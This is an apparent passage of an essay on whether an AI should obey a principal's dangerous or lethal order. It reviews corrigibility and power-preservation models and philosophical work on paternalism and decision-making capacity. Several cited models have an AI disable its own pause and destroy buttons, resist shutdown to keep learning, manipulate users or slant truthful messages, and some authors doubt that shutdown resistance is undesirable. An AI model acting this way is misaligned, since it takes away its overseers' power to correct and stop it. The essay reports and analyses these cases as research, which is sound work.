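In a 2025 follow-up essay, Harms reported a much worse problem. The measure subtracts how well things go when the principal acts on random values, so an AI can raise the score by making those imagined cases go badly. He had wrongly assumed that doing this would also hurt the principal in the first term.

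Alice's dinner can illustrate his general argument. Suppose she always orders her favourite dish, her servants can also read her true wishes from her face, and the kitchen stocks a poison that she would rate at −100 whatever her tastes. The servants bring the poison if her order matches the wishes they read in her face, and bring what she ordered if it doesn't.

1. In the first term of the formula, the order comes from Alice's real values and the face from random ones. She orders pizza. Two times in three the face shows a different favourite, so she gets the pizza, worth 80. One time in three they agree and she gets poison, worth −100. The average is 20.
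2. In the second term, the order and the face come from the same random values. They always agree, so she always gets poison, and the average is −100.
3. Her measured power is 20 − (−100), or 120. If the servants simply brought what she ordered, it would be 80 − 13.3, or about 67.

An AI built to maximise this score would choose the poison rule. In real life, people's orders usually match their wishes, so the servants would poison Alice almost every time she asked for dinner and would obey her only in rare cases.

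Harms concluded that, on a larger scale, the AI would want to make the universe as bad as possible according to as many values as possible. It might make itself incorrigible and turn everything within reach into garbage, or torture people.

Harms considered two repairs. The first drops the subtracted term. This removes the reward for ruin, but the AI may then serve whatever values are most common or simple when an order is ambiguous. If gathering power would serve most values, the AI might gather it while waiting for the principal to clarify. The second repair adds another layer of imagined values, which complicates the formula and keeps the minus sign. Harms preferred to abandon the formalism, except as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who read the original had pointed out the error, though he thought few had checked the mathematics closely.

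Harms still supports CAST. He had warned from the start that the equations were wrong in some way and should not be central to any training process, and he trusted well-chosen examples more. The training material by Potham and Harms relies on such examples.

The ten-period example does not use the faulty subtraction, so the error does not affect its conclusion. Anyone who wants an AI to care about its principal's control over time has to decide how much weight to give present control, and that decision can determine whether the AI obeys an order that would kill the principal.

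### Counting the goals a person can reach

Later work has tried to measure human power without Harms's subtraction. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many different goals a person could reach. For each possible goal *g*, let *C*<sub>*g*</sub> be the probability that the person reaches it if they try. Their power is then

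power = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>*ζ*</sup>

where *ζ* is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has three bits of power. The AI never tries to learn which goal the person actually has.

The supplement to that paper contains a model of self-harm that comes close to the lethal order. An AI can give someone a pill that puts them in a permanent coma. Without the pill, the person can effectively reach *x* goals. With it they can reach slightly more, *x* + *v*, because falling into a coma is one more thing they could choose to do. (Here *v* is a number between 0 and 1.) In the coma they can reach only one goal, staying alive. The person takes the pill with probability *p* in each period, and the AI multiplies the importance of each successive period by a discount factor *γ*. When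 *x* is large, the AI hands over the pill only if

*p* ≲ ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × (*v*/*x*²)

With *γ* at 0.99 and *x* at 100, the probability that the person takes the pill in any period must be less than about one in a million. Heitzig and Potham conclude that an AI that cares realistically about the future will provide the pill only to someone who almost certainly won't use it. A sincere request for the pill would presumably mean the person is more likely to take it, which would make the AI less willing to provide it.

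As in the ten-period example, an AI that cares only about the present gives the opposite answer, because having the pill is an extra option now. But for someone who is certain to swallow the pill at once, the AI provides it under the full version of the condition only if the next period counts for less than about one ten-thousandth as much as the present one. In the ten-period example, a factor of about a half was enough to change the answer.

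The difference comes from how the two models value a single order. The ten-period example counts obedience as a full period's worth of control, while the coma model counts the pill as one option among a hundred, to be weighed against losing nearly all the others. A defender of the autonomy reading would object to counting options, because a person who wants one thing badly gains little from ninety-nine things they do not want. The answer therefore depends on both the weight given to the present and whether control means getting what one has asked for or being able to get many things one might ask for.

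### Irreversible orders, death and the off switch

Elsewhere in the same work, the AI looks more obedient. It asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, partly because waiting keeps the person's options open, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice. With a 10% error rate and a patient human, the AI in the 2025 model asks for confirmation twice. In Heitzig and Potham's revised calculation, from their 2026 paper, it asks only once, because the new formula also penalizes the time a successful confirmation takes.

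This result does not contradict the coma model. It covers only a choice between two tasks, A and B, neither of which harms the person, by an AI that gives no weight to the future. When obeying would destroy the person's later power and the AI gives weight to that power, the coma model applies, and in it the AI usually withholds its help. The 2026 paper repeats that conclusion for means of self-harm in general, but as a hypothesis without a formal analysis.

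An AI that protects a person's future power also has a reason to protect itself. In one of the 2026 calculations, a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a real chance that the person will use the destroy button, the AI disables that button. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause in each period is below about one in eleven. This is close to what Harms feared from averaging, and it violates the first requirement of Soares and colleagues, that a corrigible AI tolerate being turned off. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI may refuse to be destroyed or even paused, but they are not sure this is undesirable, since the AI refuses only when doing so increases human power overall.

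This result is awkward for the preservation reading, because the same concern for the principal's future power that leads the AI to withhold the pill also leads it to disable its off switch. A designer who wants only the first behaviour has to add a separate rule about shutdown.

These models must also handle death carefully. The 2026 formula combines several people's power by adding up a penalty for each person, which is large for the powerless and shrinks towards zero as a person's power grows. If a programmer removed the dead from the list of people, their penalties would vanish, and a death would improve the score as much as making that person all-powerful. The coma model avoids this by keeping the comatose person on the list with one remaining goal. A model of death would also have to keep the dead on the list and specify how powerless they are. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this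 case, though they expect difficulties over who counts as human.

They suggest two changes that bear on a dying principal. One is to track each person's power over a lifetime and let life expectancy influence how much the future counts. Someone with weeks to live would then have less future power to weigh against a present order. The other is to have the AI help its principal in any way that does not reduce long-run human power. This limit would make the preservation reading precise, but if the principal were the only person in the model, it would rule out nearly every lethal order, however well considered.

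None of these models has had a serious test. In all five training runs of the 2025 paper's only experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated human could pass. But the task didn't endanger the human, and the robot received no order it might need to refuse.

### Actual wishes and working switches

Harms measures power over things a person might want, as do Heitzig and Potham. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who take advice from an AI, instead gives the person a single set of actual values, fixed at the start, and requires that a measure of power not depend on any distribution over other possible values. It defines loss of power as the gap between what the person as they were at the start could have attained and what actually happens.

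This change could reverse the verdict on a lethal order. If the principal's initial values favour death, an AI that refuses to help them die creates a gap, while one that helps may leave none. If the principal wanted to live at first and came to want death through the AI's advice, their death would count as a loss even though they asked for it. Unlike a plain average or a count of options, the measure distinguishes a settled wish from one the AI produced. But it depends heavily on choosing the right starting point. For someone who was already severely depressed when they first used the AI, the initial values might be the ones in doubt.

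Nayebi's design includes a narrower measure, a separate reward of 1 if the AI's off switch works and 0 if it does not. The death of the person who would have pressed the switch does not appear to change this reward, so an AI could keep a perfect score for preserving correction with nobody left to correct it. To support the preservation reading, the measure would have to include the person as well as the switch.

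## Formal models of obeying a person who makes mistakes

A principal who orders something dangerous may be making a mistake. Assistance games can model such mistakes, which a measure of power cannot. In these games a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the usual premises. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Obedience is not among these premises, so the machine obeys only when doing so serves the shared goal.

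### What a machine gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple game of this kind. A robot is considering an action, and the person knows the action's value to them but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

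They proved that waiting is never worse than the other two choices if the person is rational, meaning the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the person will block the action if it is bad.

The game also fits a dangerous order, if the action is something the principal has asked for and the announcement is a request for confirmation. As an illustration that does not come from the paper, suppose an AI thinks a solo expedition has a 30% chance of being worth +10 to the principal, all things considered, and a 70% chance of being worth −10. Booking it without asking is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average. If the AI asks first and the principal always answers correctly, the trip goes ahead only when it is good for him, so asking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average.

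| How often the principal answers wrongly | Book at once | Refuse | Ask, then do as he says | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With these stakes, the AI should leave the choice to the principal as long as his error rate is below the probability the AI gives to the trip being worthwhile. An AI that puts this probability at 5% should refuse once he errs more than 5% of the time. Greater harm also lowers the limit on his error rate. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, the limit in the original example falls from 30% to about 4%.

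On this arithmetic a lethal order is where the person's answer counts for least. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid that result by assuming that people err less when more is at stake. Their "noisily rational" person allows an action of value *U* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>)

where *β* measures irrationality. With *β* at 5, the person wrongly approves an action worth −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth −100 only about twice in a billion. Someone in despair may well be least reliable exactly where this formula makes them most reliable. The single number *β* also has to stand in for everything a doctor would assess as decision-making capacity.

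If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

gain = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot stands to learn from the person's answer, and the second is what it would lose if the answers were random. An AI that judges an order to be very bad for the person, has little doubt about this, and expects him to insist will therefore expect to lose by leaving the decision to him. If it treats his insistence as a symptom unrelated to what is good for him, *π*′ is zero and it gains nothing by asking.

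A robot that is certain of an action's value will defer to a person only if that person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But by the same result, an AI that was sure a fallible patient would be better off dead would have a reason to turn off his ventilator without asking him.

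Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Some uncertainty is still essential, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person is imperfectly rational.

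### When disobedience serves the person better

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead models a robot that learns from orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or another. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as safety or cost. The person knows the weights but sometimes mistakenly orders an action that isn't the best by those weights. The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received.

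Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. Over time it comes to follow only the orders that are the person's best choice. The worse the person's decisions, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

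"Better" here means better by the person's own weights. The result therefore supports overruling an instruction only when it is a mistake by those weights. If the weights favour a dangerous action, a robot that knows them carries it out.

But the robot's model may be wrong. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

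In a three-option example from the paper, relabelled here as an expedition, an AI wrongly refuses an order because its model is missing a feature. The principal orders the known route, and the AI's model includes safety and comfort but not solitude.

| Option | Safety | Comfort | Solitude (missing from the AI's model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Known route, alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
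| Harder route, alone | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the principal values safety and comfort, staying at home scores highest. If he dislikes them, the harder route does. No weights on those two features make the known route the single best choice, so the AI treats his order to take it as a mistake, however often he repeats it. If the model also includes solitude with a weight of 3, and gives safety and comfort a weight of 1 each, staying at home scores 2, the known route 3 and the harder route 1, so his order makes sense.

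An AI without the last column cannot tell whether a man is confused or values something its model leaves out. The robots in the paper receive only orders. A conversation might help, because the man could explain himself, but only if the AI could then add a new feature to its model.

Milli and colleagues propose a partial remedy. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of those orders its own model can explain. If the model explains too few, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this worked when the model was missing features. It would probably work less well for dangerous orders, because requests for coffee and calendar entries reveal little about how much someone values being alone in the mountains. The model could therefore explain every ordinary order and still be wrong about the first dangerous one. Milli and colleagues generally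 advise that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the reverse situation, in which the machine knows something the person does not, using a guide dog whose handler tells it to step into a road. The handler can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the dog can tell which are harmful. The dog earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless action, so its best policy is to obey unless the order is harmful.

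This is a good case for refusing an uninformed order, but the model has no step at which the dog explains the danger and the handler decides to go anyway. It also classifies every action as goal-reaching, harmful or neither, so it cannot represent a person whose goal is itself harmful. If a designer classified such a goal as harm, the leader would start in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states where the follower can block harm forever and the leader never reaches the goal. The follower would earn another point each time the leader repeated the order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a fuller sequence, in which an agent that detects a harmful command may ask for clarification or suggest another plan, and overrides the command if necessary.

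### Fully updated deference

The off-switch result depends on the person's answer being the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this possibility into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

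*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem of fully updated deference with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. It now rules out blue paperclips but cannot choose between the other two theories. Allowing the shutdown would let people pursue whatever they really want, but the AI has a better option, which is to stay on, find out which theory is right and act on it. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no reason left to defer.

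Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that the AI would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had something to learn. He said the objection works only if the AI's starting assumptions assign zero probability to the truth, which designers should avoid. He added that an AI whose picture of human values was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. According to the essay, the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

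Russell and Yudkowsky were arguing about superintelligence and all human values, but the missing column in the expedition example is a small case of a model that cannot be corrected. Suppose an AI has looked after a man on a ventilator for ten years when he tells it to turn the machine off. If it thinks it has nothing more to learn about him, it will attribute the order to a bad night. It may be right, but if it is wrong, he cannot correct it by insisting, because it already expects a man having a bad night to insist.

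### Guaranteeing the power to stop

Carey and Everitt approach the problem through the person's ability to call a halt. They define an AI as shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever the person asks.
2. *Vigilance*: it ensures that the person asks whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse for them than shutting it down.
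3. *Caution*: shutting it down would leave the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

The third condition closes a loophole, since an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Such an AI provably benefits its user on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the user asks the AI to stop, and it does. In all other cases, the user does at least as well as if the AI had stopped, and stopping is no worse than neutral.

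A second theorem, on autonomy, is that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to what Carey and Everitt call non-obstruction. If the person's values changed, and their instructions with them, the AI would still leave them at least as well off as if it had shut down, provided the change did not make them less vigilant. An AI that works out for itself when to shut down lacks this guarantee. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and ignores his instructions, but correctly infers when he would want it to stop. If he came to care simply about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave him worse off than if it had shut down.

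The vigilance condition fails when a user is not alert to a danger. For example, someone who clicks through a warning without reading it does not ask the AI to stop when they should. The condition depends only on the information the person has, so it can still hold when nothing pointed to the danger. A person in that situation can be fully vigilant and still die, because the theorem guarantees a benefit only on average.

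When the user wants the harmful outcome, the answer depends on what "utility" means. If it means the user's own values, the outcome is not a harm by that standard, every condition can hold, and the AI benefits the user by going ahead. If it means health or length of life, vigilance fails again, because the user sees the danger and does not tell the AI to stop. The AI could restore vigilance only by getting the user to change course. Carey and Everitt concede that their definition would allow the AI to manipulate someone into vigilance if it did enough good to compensate.

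The case of the patient on the ventilator can violate a different condition, caution. If the same system runs the AI and the ventilator, "turn it off" is a request for shutdown, and obedience requires the AI to comply. Vigilance also holds, since the definition lets people ask for shutdown more often than they need to. But caution fails if the patient loses something of value by dying. The guarantee of autonomy still holds because it does not depend on caution, but the guarantee of benefit is lost.

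The theorems cover only instructions to stop. An AI that declined to book the solo expedition could meet all three conditions, so the theorems do not establish the autonomy reading's claim that an AI must carry out a confirmed order. Carey and Everitt write that designers must limit user control where requests are unreasonable or harmful.

### Nayebi's ranking and a lethal order

The AI in Nayebi's design has five objectives, weighted so that the lower ones cannot tempt it away from the first:

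1. *Deference*: propose an action and wait for the human to reply ON or OFF. Acting without waiting scores badly, and so does switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: leave unchanged the probability that an OFF reply would work.
3. *Truthfulness*: say nothing false.
4. *Low impact*: avoid changing what remains possible, including the chance that somebody will switch the AI off.
5. *Usefulness*: do the task well.

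Nayebi does not discuss an order that would kill the only person able to use the switch, so the following is an inference from his definitions.

In the one-round game, the AI proposes to carry out the order and waits. The principal replies ON, and the action goes ahead. The second objective does not prevent this, because a working switch satisfies it even if nobody is left to press it. The fourth objective counts the loss, but it ranks too low to stop the AI from waiting for an answer and accepting it. It can still influence what the AI tells the principal while it waits. Among truthful messages, the AI would favour those most likely to produce an OFF. Every sentence would be honest, but the account would be too one-sided for the principal's confirmation to count as informed.

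The result is different in the game with many rounds, where the AI chooses which action to propose. Any proposal, including one to do nothing, gets the maximum score for deference. The fourth objective outranks usefulness, so it can lead the AI never to propose the lethal action. Nayebi also adds a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1, and counts an AI as corrigible only if no move it makes is expected to raise that measure above what it would be if the AI did nothing. The designer decides how much each action adds. If the designer counts the death of the sole overseer as lost control, a corrigible AI cannot submit the order for approval. It also cannot propose anything with even a small chance of killing him, so the rule, like premise P1 of the preservation argument, has no threshold.

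The same ranking thus supports the autonomy reading in one version of the game and the preservation reading in the other, because "deference" in this design means asking before acting, not doing what one is told. An AI can ask permission for everything it does and still never offer to do what its principal wants.

### Why welfare and control separate

Nayebi's proof that a corrigible AI can leave someone worse off uses a person much like the insistent principal. This person's payoff is −2 if the AI acts and −1 if it is shut down, but the person always replies ON. The AI waits for the reply, tells the truth and acts when told to, so the person gets −2 instead of −1. In the opposite example, an AI disables its off switch and does something mildly good, which benefits the person but leaves them with no control.

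The gains from waiting in the off-switch game, the advantage of Milli's disobedient robot and Carey and Everitt's first theorem all concern welfare, meaning how well things go by the person's own preferences. Each requires either that the person's instructions be reasonably good evidence of those preferences or that the machine can correct for the errors. Non-obstruction and Nayebi's first two objectives mainly concern control, which requires the machine's behaviour to depend on the person's instructions, whether or not they are wise. When the person gives a mistaken order, their instructions become weaker evidence of their preferences, but the machine's behaviour can depend on those instructions as much as before. But once Milli's robot has learned the person's preferences perfectly, it takes the best action whatever the person orders, so the person has no power by Harms's measure.

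More mathematics would not enable the AI to determine whether a particular lethal order is a mistake, because all the welfare results assume a utility function that defines what counts as a mistake. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their own conditions have this problem. Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and a designer who could write that down would have little need for an AI that takes instructions.

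## Philosophical arguments about protecting people from themselves

A model with a utility function defines what counts as a mistake, but in real life people disagree about whether a dangerous choice is one, and someone must have the final say. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about who that should be, mostly with governments and doctors in mind. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good. Soft paternalism permits this only when the person's choice is uninformed, coerced or otherwise not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is informed and voluntary.

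Harms's Cora practises informed confirmation, which is a form of soft paternalism. Under the preservation reading, however, the AI would refuse a lethal order no matter how well the principal understood it.

### Mill's bridge and Mill's slave

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. If someone's conduct concerns only himself, others may advise him, try to persuade him or avoid him, but not compel him.

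Mill tested the principle on a man who starts across an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall in the water. When the harm is possible but not certain, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

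The solo expedition fits this rule well. The ventilator fits it less well, because Mill's advice about warnings applies only when harm is uncertain, and switching off the ventilator makes death certain. Mill does not discuss a man who knows the bridge will fall and wants to fall with it. Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, interprets Mill as saying that this man should also be left alone once somebody has warned him.

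Mill also argued that the law may require a warning label on poisons, since every buyer would want to know what he has bought. He thought requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because it would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with a legitimate use for it. When a user tells an AI to cancel a prescription, stating the risk first is like requiring the label, while demanding a psychiatrist's letter first is like requiring the certificate.

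Mill made one exception to his ban on paternalism. Most countries treated a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, and he agreed. He argued that freedom cannot require that a man be "free not to be free". His reason was that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him.

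Mill's argument against contracts to sell oneself into slavery is the closest classical argument to the preservation reading. He held that a person's liberty does not include the freedom to give it up, and under the preservation reading, a principal's control over an AI likewise does not include the power to end that control for good. The remedies also match, since Mill asked only that law and opinion not enforce the contract, and the AI need only decline to help.

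But the argument seems to forbid too much. Mill admitted that his reasons applied far beyond slavery, and that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom. Anyone who enlists in an army gives up some later liberty, and Mill didn't say how much is too much. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin drew a narrower principle from the passage: interference is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Even this principle allows a great deal of interference. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy* (1983), Feinberg imagines someone dragged kicking from a police state into a liberal democracy. The person has more options afterwards, but being dragged there still violated their autonomy.

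Feinberg's explanation is that freedom and autonomy are different. A person's freedom is the range of options open to them, and it is one good among many. Their autonomy is their right to decide, which includes the right to trade freedom for something else. He compares the person to a country. If Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and foreign powers used threats to stop it, they would violate Canada's sovereignty now, even though they preserved its future independence. Similarly, a rational adult could have very good reasons for giving away all his possessions, ending his life or, in the most extreme case, selling himself into slavery. If Feinberg is right, the mistake in premise P4 of the preservation argument is to weigh control now against control later, because doing so treats the right to decide as a range of options.

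Death also differs from slavery in that it leaves nobody whose later objections must be overridden. A slave may come to want to leave, and enforcing the contract then means using force against him. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, argues that Mill should have permitted intervention only against harm to which the victim does not consent, whoever causes it. By that test, a slave who has changed his mind is suffering a harm he no longer consents to, while a man who dies by his own considered order cannot later withdraw his consent. A defender of the preservation reading can correctly answer that death ends liberty even more completely than slavery does, but this supports only the half of Mill's argument about liberty defeating its own purpose, and that half forbids too much.

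### Whether the choice is really his

Feinberg mainly asks whether a dangerous choice is truly the person's own. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and acts without pressure, compulsion, clouded judgement or defective reasoning. Most choices fall somewhat short of this. In Feinberg's view, those that fall far short are as alien to the person as somebody else's choices, so preventing them does not override the person's own will.

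He illustrates the point with a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor believes will harm him. The patient might reply in three ways:

- *He says the drug is harmless.* He is wrong about a medical fact, so taking the drug is not what he means to do, and the state may protect him from his ignorance.
- *He says that harm is what he wants.* This is so unusual that others may presume something has impaired his judgement. But if he convinces an objective panel that nothing has, the state must let him go ahead.
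- *He says the pleasure is worth the harm.* This may be a considered philosophy of life, and the state has no business declaring it unsound.

An AI that asks for informed confirmation could hear any of these replies. Only the first shows that the principal has misunderstood, while the second calls for an enquiry into his state of mind. Feinberg also holds that we must always presume a wish to die to be involuntary and harmful to others until it is shown not to be, which he says is possible in some cases.

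The presumption justifies stopping a person only temporarily. A policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may restrain him by force. A tribunal then determines whether the man is calm, competent and free, without judging whether his choice is wise. The stronger the presumption against him, the stricter the tribunal's standard of evidence should be. Cora's enquiries into Prince's state of mind had no clear stopping point, but under this approach they would end when the evidence outweighed the presumption.

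Feinberg developed the position in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his treatise on the moral limits of the criminal law. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice need only be "voluntary enough", and that the degree of voluntariness required rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm. Someone risking all his savings would have to be better informed and calmer than someone risking a week's wages. Someone giving a lethal order would have to meet the highest standard, but it would still be possible to meet it.

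### The case for going further

Dworkin thinks Mill's own reasoning leaves room for more interference. He quotes a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* in which Mill trusts people's judgement of their own interests less when they make an irrevocable decision before they have any experience of its result. Dworkin also argues that because people know they are sometimes rash, weak-willed or ignorant, it would be rational for them to agree beforehand to certain limits on what they may do, as a kind of insurance.

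The case for this insurance is strongest when a decision is far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Dworkin notes that learning chess is hard to undo, since a keen player will lose some free time for years, but it does not put his whole way of life at risk. Suicide meets all three conditions. Dworkin still sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban on it, but he thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period, because they know that fear and depression can pass. He also imagines a board made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant. The board would have to talk with the applicant, but he would not need its approval.

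This is still close to soft paternalism, since a clear-headed person who waits gets his way. Dworkin moves towards hard paternalism with the example of a driver who knows the statistics on seat belts but cares more about the bother of fastening one. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational, and he regards a seat-belt law as a trivial restriction that prevents serious injuries. A ban on mountain climbing would be much harder to justify, because climbing may be part of how a person sees himself. The solo expedition is more like climbing than like driving without a belt.

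Dworkin adds two safeguards. The burden of proof lies on whoever wants to interfere, on the principle "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". If a less restrictive measure would achieve the same end, the authorities must use it, even at great expense.

Arneson defends hard paternalism more directly, reversing the position of his earlier article *Mill versus Paternalism*, which defended Mill's ban on paternalism against Dworkin and Feinberg. He now argues that no right is worth upholding when the interference is slight and the harm it would prevent is enormous. He also suspects that such a ban mainly benefits people who choose well and leaves bad choosers to suffer.

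Arneson's main example is a young man called Tom, who wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as losing a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. Tom is not ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles give Tom a right to die, which Arneson finds unacceptable. He thinks people have a duty not to throw away the chance of a worthwhile life, and that others may sometimes enforce that duty. The duty weakens as that chance disappears, so Arneson would allow someone in incurable pain to end their own life.

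The example depends on our knowing that Tom's choice is voluntary. An observer would not know this, so Feinberg's presumption would probably justify holding Tom back until his disappointment faded. The two philosophers therefore disagree in practice only about someone who passes every test and still wants to die for a reason that others find frivolous. In such a case, an AI might dismiss a serious reason for dying as frivolous if its model of the principal leaves out something he values, as with solitude on the expedition.

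### Whether refusing to help is paternalism

Force and criminal law clearly restrict a person, but it is less clear that declining to help does. Dworkin's definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers omissions only if they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and for their own good. A travel agent who declines to book a dangerous trip probably does not interfere with the client's liberty if there is another agent next door.

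Seana Shiffrin proposed a different test in a 2000 article on contract law. She defined paternalism as putting one's own judgement in place of another person's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because one thinks one's own judgement is better. The travel agent is then paternalistic if she declines because she thinks the client cannot weigh the risk sensibly, even if the client books elsewhere, but not if she declines because she wants no part in a likely death. Shiffrin used this idea to defend courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A court may decline because it is unwilling to assist exploitation, not because it thinks the weaker party is a poor judge of his own interests.

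Critics object that Shiffrin's test depends too much on the refuser's motive and too little on what the refusal does to the other person. They also question whether her definition should count an act as paternalistic when nobody intends it for the other person's good, since Dworkin's definition excludes such acts.

Shiffrin's distinction is hard to apply to an AI with no standpoint of its own. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy*, Feinberg says a person has a right to an operation if the surgeon is willing, because the surgeon has autonomy too. Cora, whom Harms describes as egoless and tool-like, has no such claim to weigh against Prince's. If she declined to help, she would need another reason, such as her maker's unwillingness to take part. Claude's constitution, which lets the model refuse as a conscientious objector, leaves more room for the kind of refusal Shiffrin describes.

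The preservation reading may avoid the charge of paternalism. An AI that follows it declines a dangerous instruction so that someone can still correct it, not because it has judged what is good for the principal. The principal may find little comfort in this, since many people would rather be protected out of misguided concern than kept alive so that they can correct an AI.

Whether declining to help differs from preventing also depends on the person's alternatives. Mill objected to bans on selling a product because they infringe the buyer's liberty. If one shop refuses to sell poison, the buyer can try another, but if every shop refuses, the effect is the same as a ban. Similarly, when an assistant declines to book an expedition, the principal can still book it, unless he needs an assistant to do so and every one he could use follows the same rule.

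A paralysed patient whose AI controls his ventilator has no other way to switch it off. If the AI declines, it keeps ventilating him against his will. In 2002 the English High Court ruled that a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, had the capacity to refuse ventilation and that her hospital had acted unlawfully by continuing it. Doctors who were unwilling to withdraw the treatment had a duty to find others who would. An AI could follow the same rule by declining to switch the ventilator off and handing control of it to someone who will.

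### Decision-making capacity

The test that Feinberg's tribunal needs already exists in medicine and law as decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has it. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The Act also says that nobody may treat a person as lacking capacity merely because they make an unwise decision.

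That last rule prevents circular reasoning. Without it, a doctor could treat a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment as proof that the patient was unfit to refuse, and an AI could likewise treat every lethal order as evidence that the person giving it was unfit to decide. The content of a decision still matters, because a bizarre choice can be a good reason to carry out an assessment, as in Feinberg's example of the hand.

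Like Cora's checks, the test does not detect coercion, so Prince would pass it even at gunpoint. A designer would need a separate check for pressure from other people.

Philosophers disagree about whether the standard for competence should rise with the stakes. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that patients should have to show better understanding and reasoning when their choice threatens serious harm compared with the alternatives. A patient could then be competent to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accepted this result because they thought assessments of competence should balance respect for a patient's choice against protection from its consequences, and that balance is different for accepting the operation than for refusing it.

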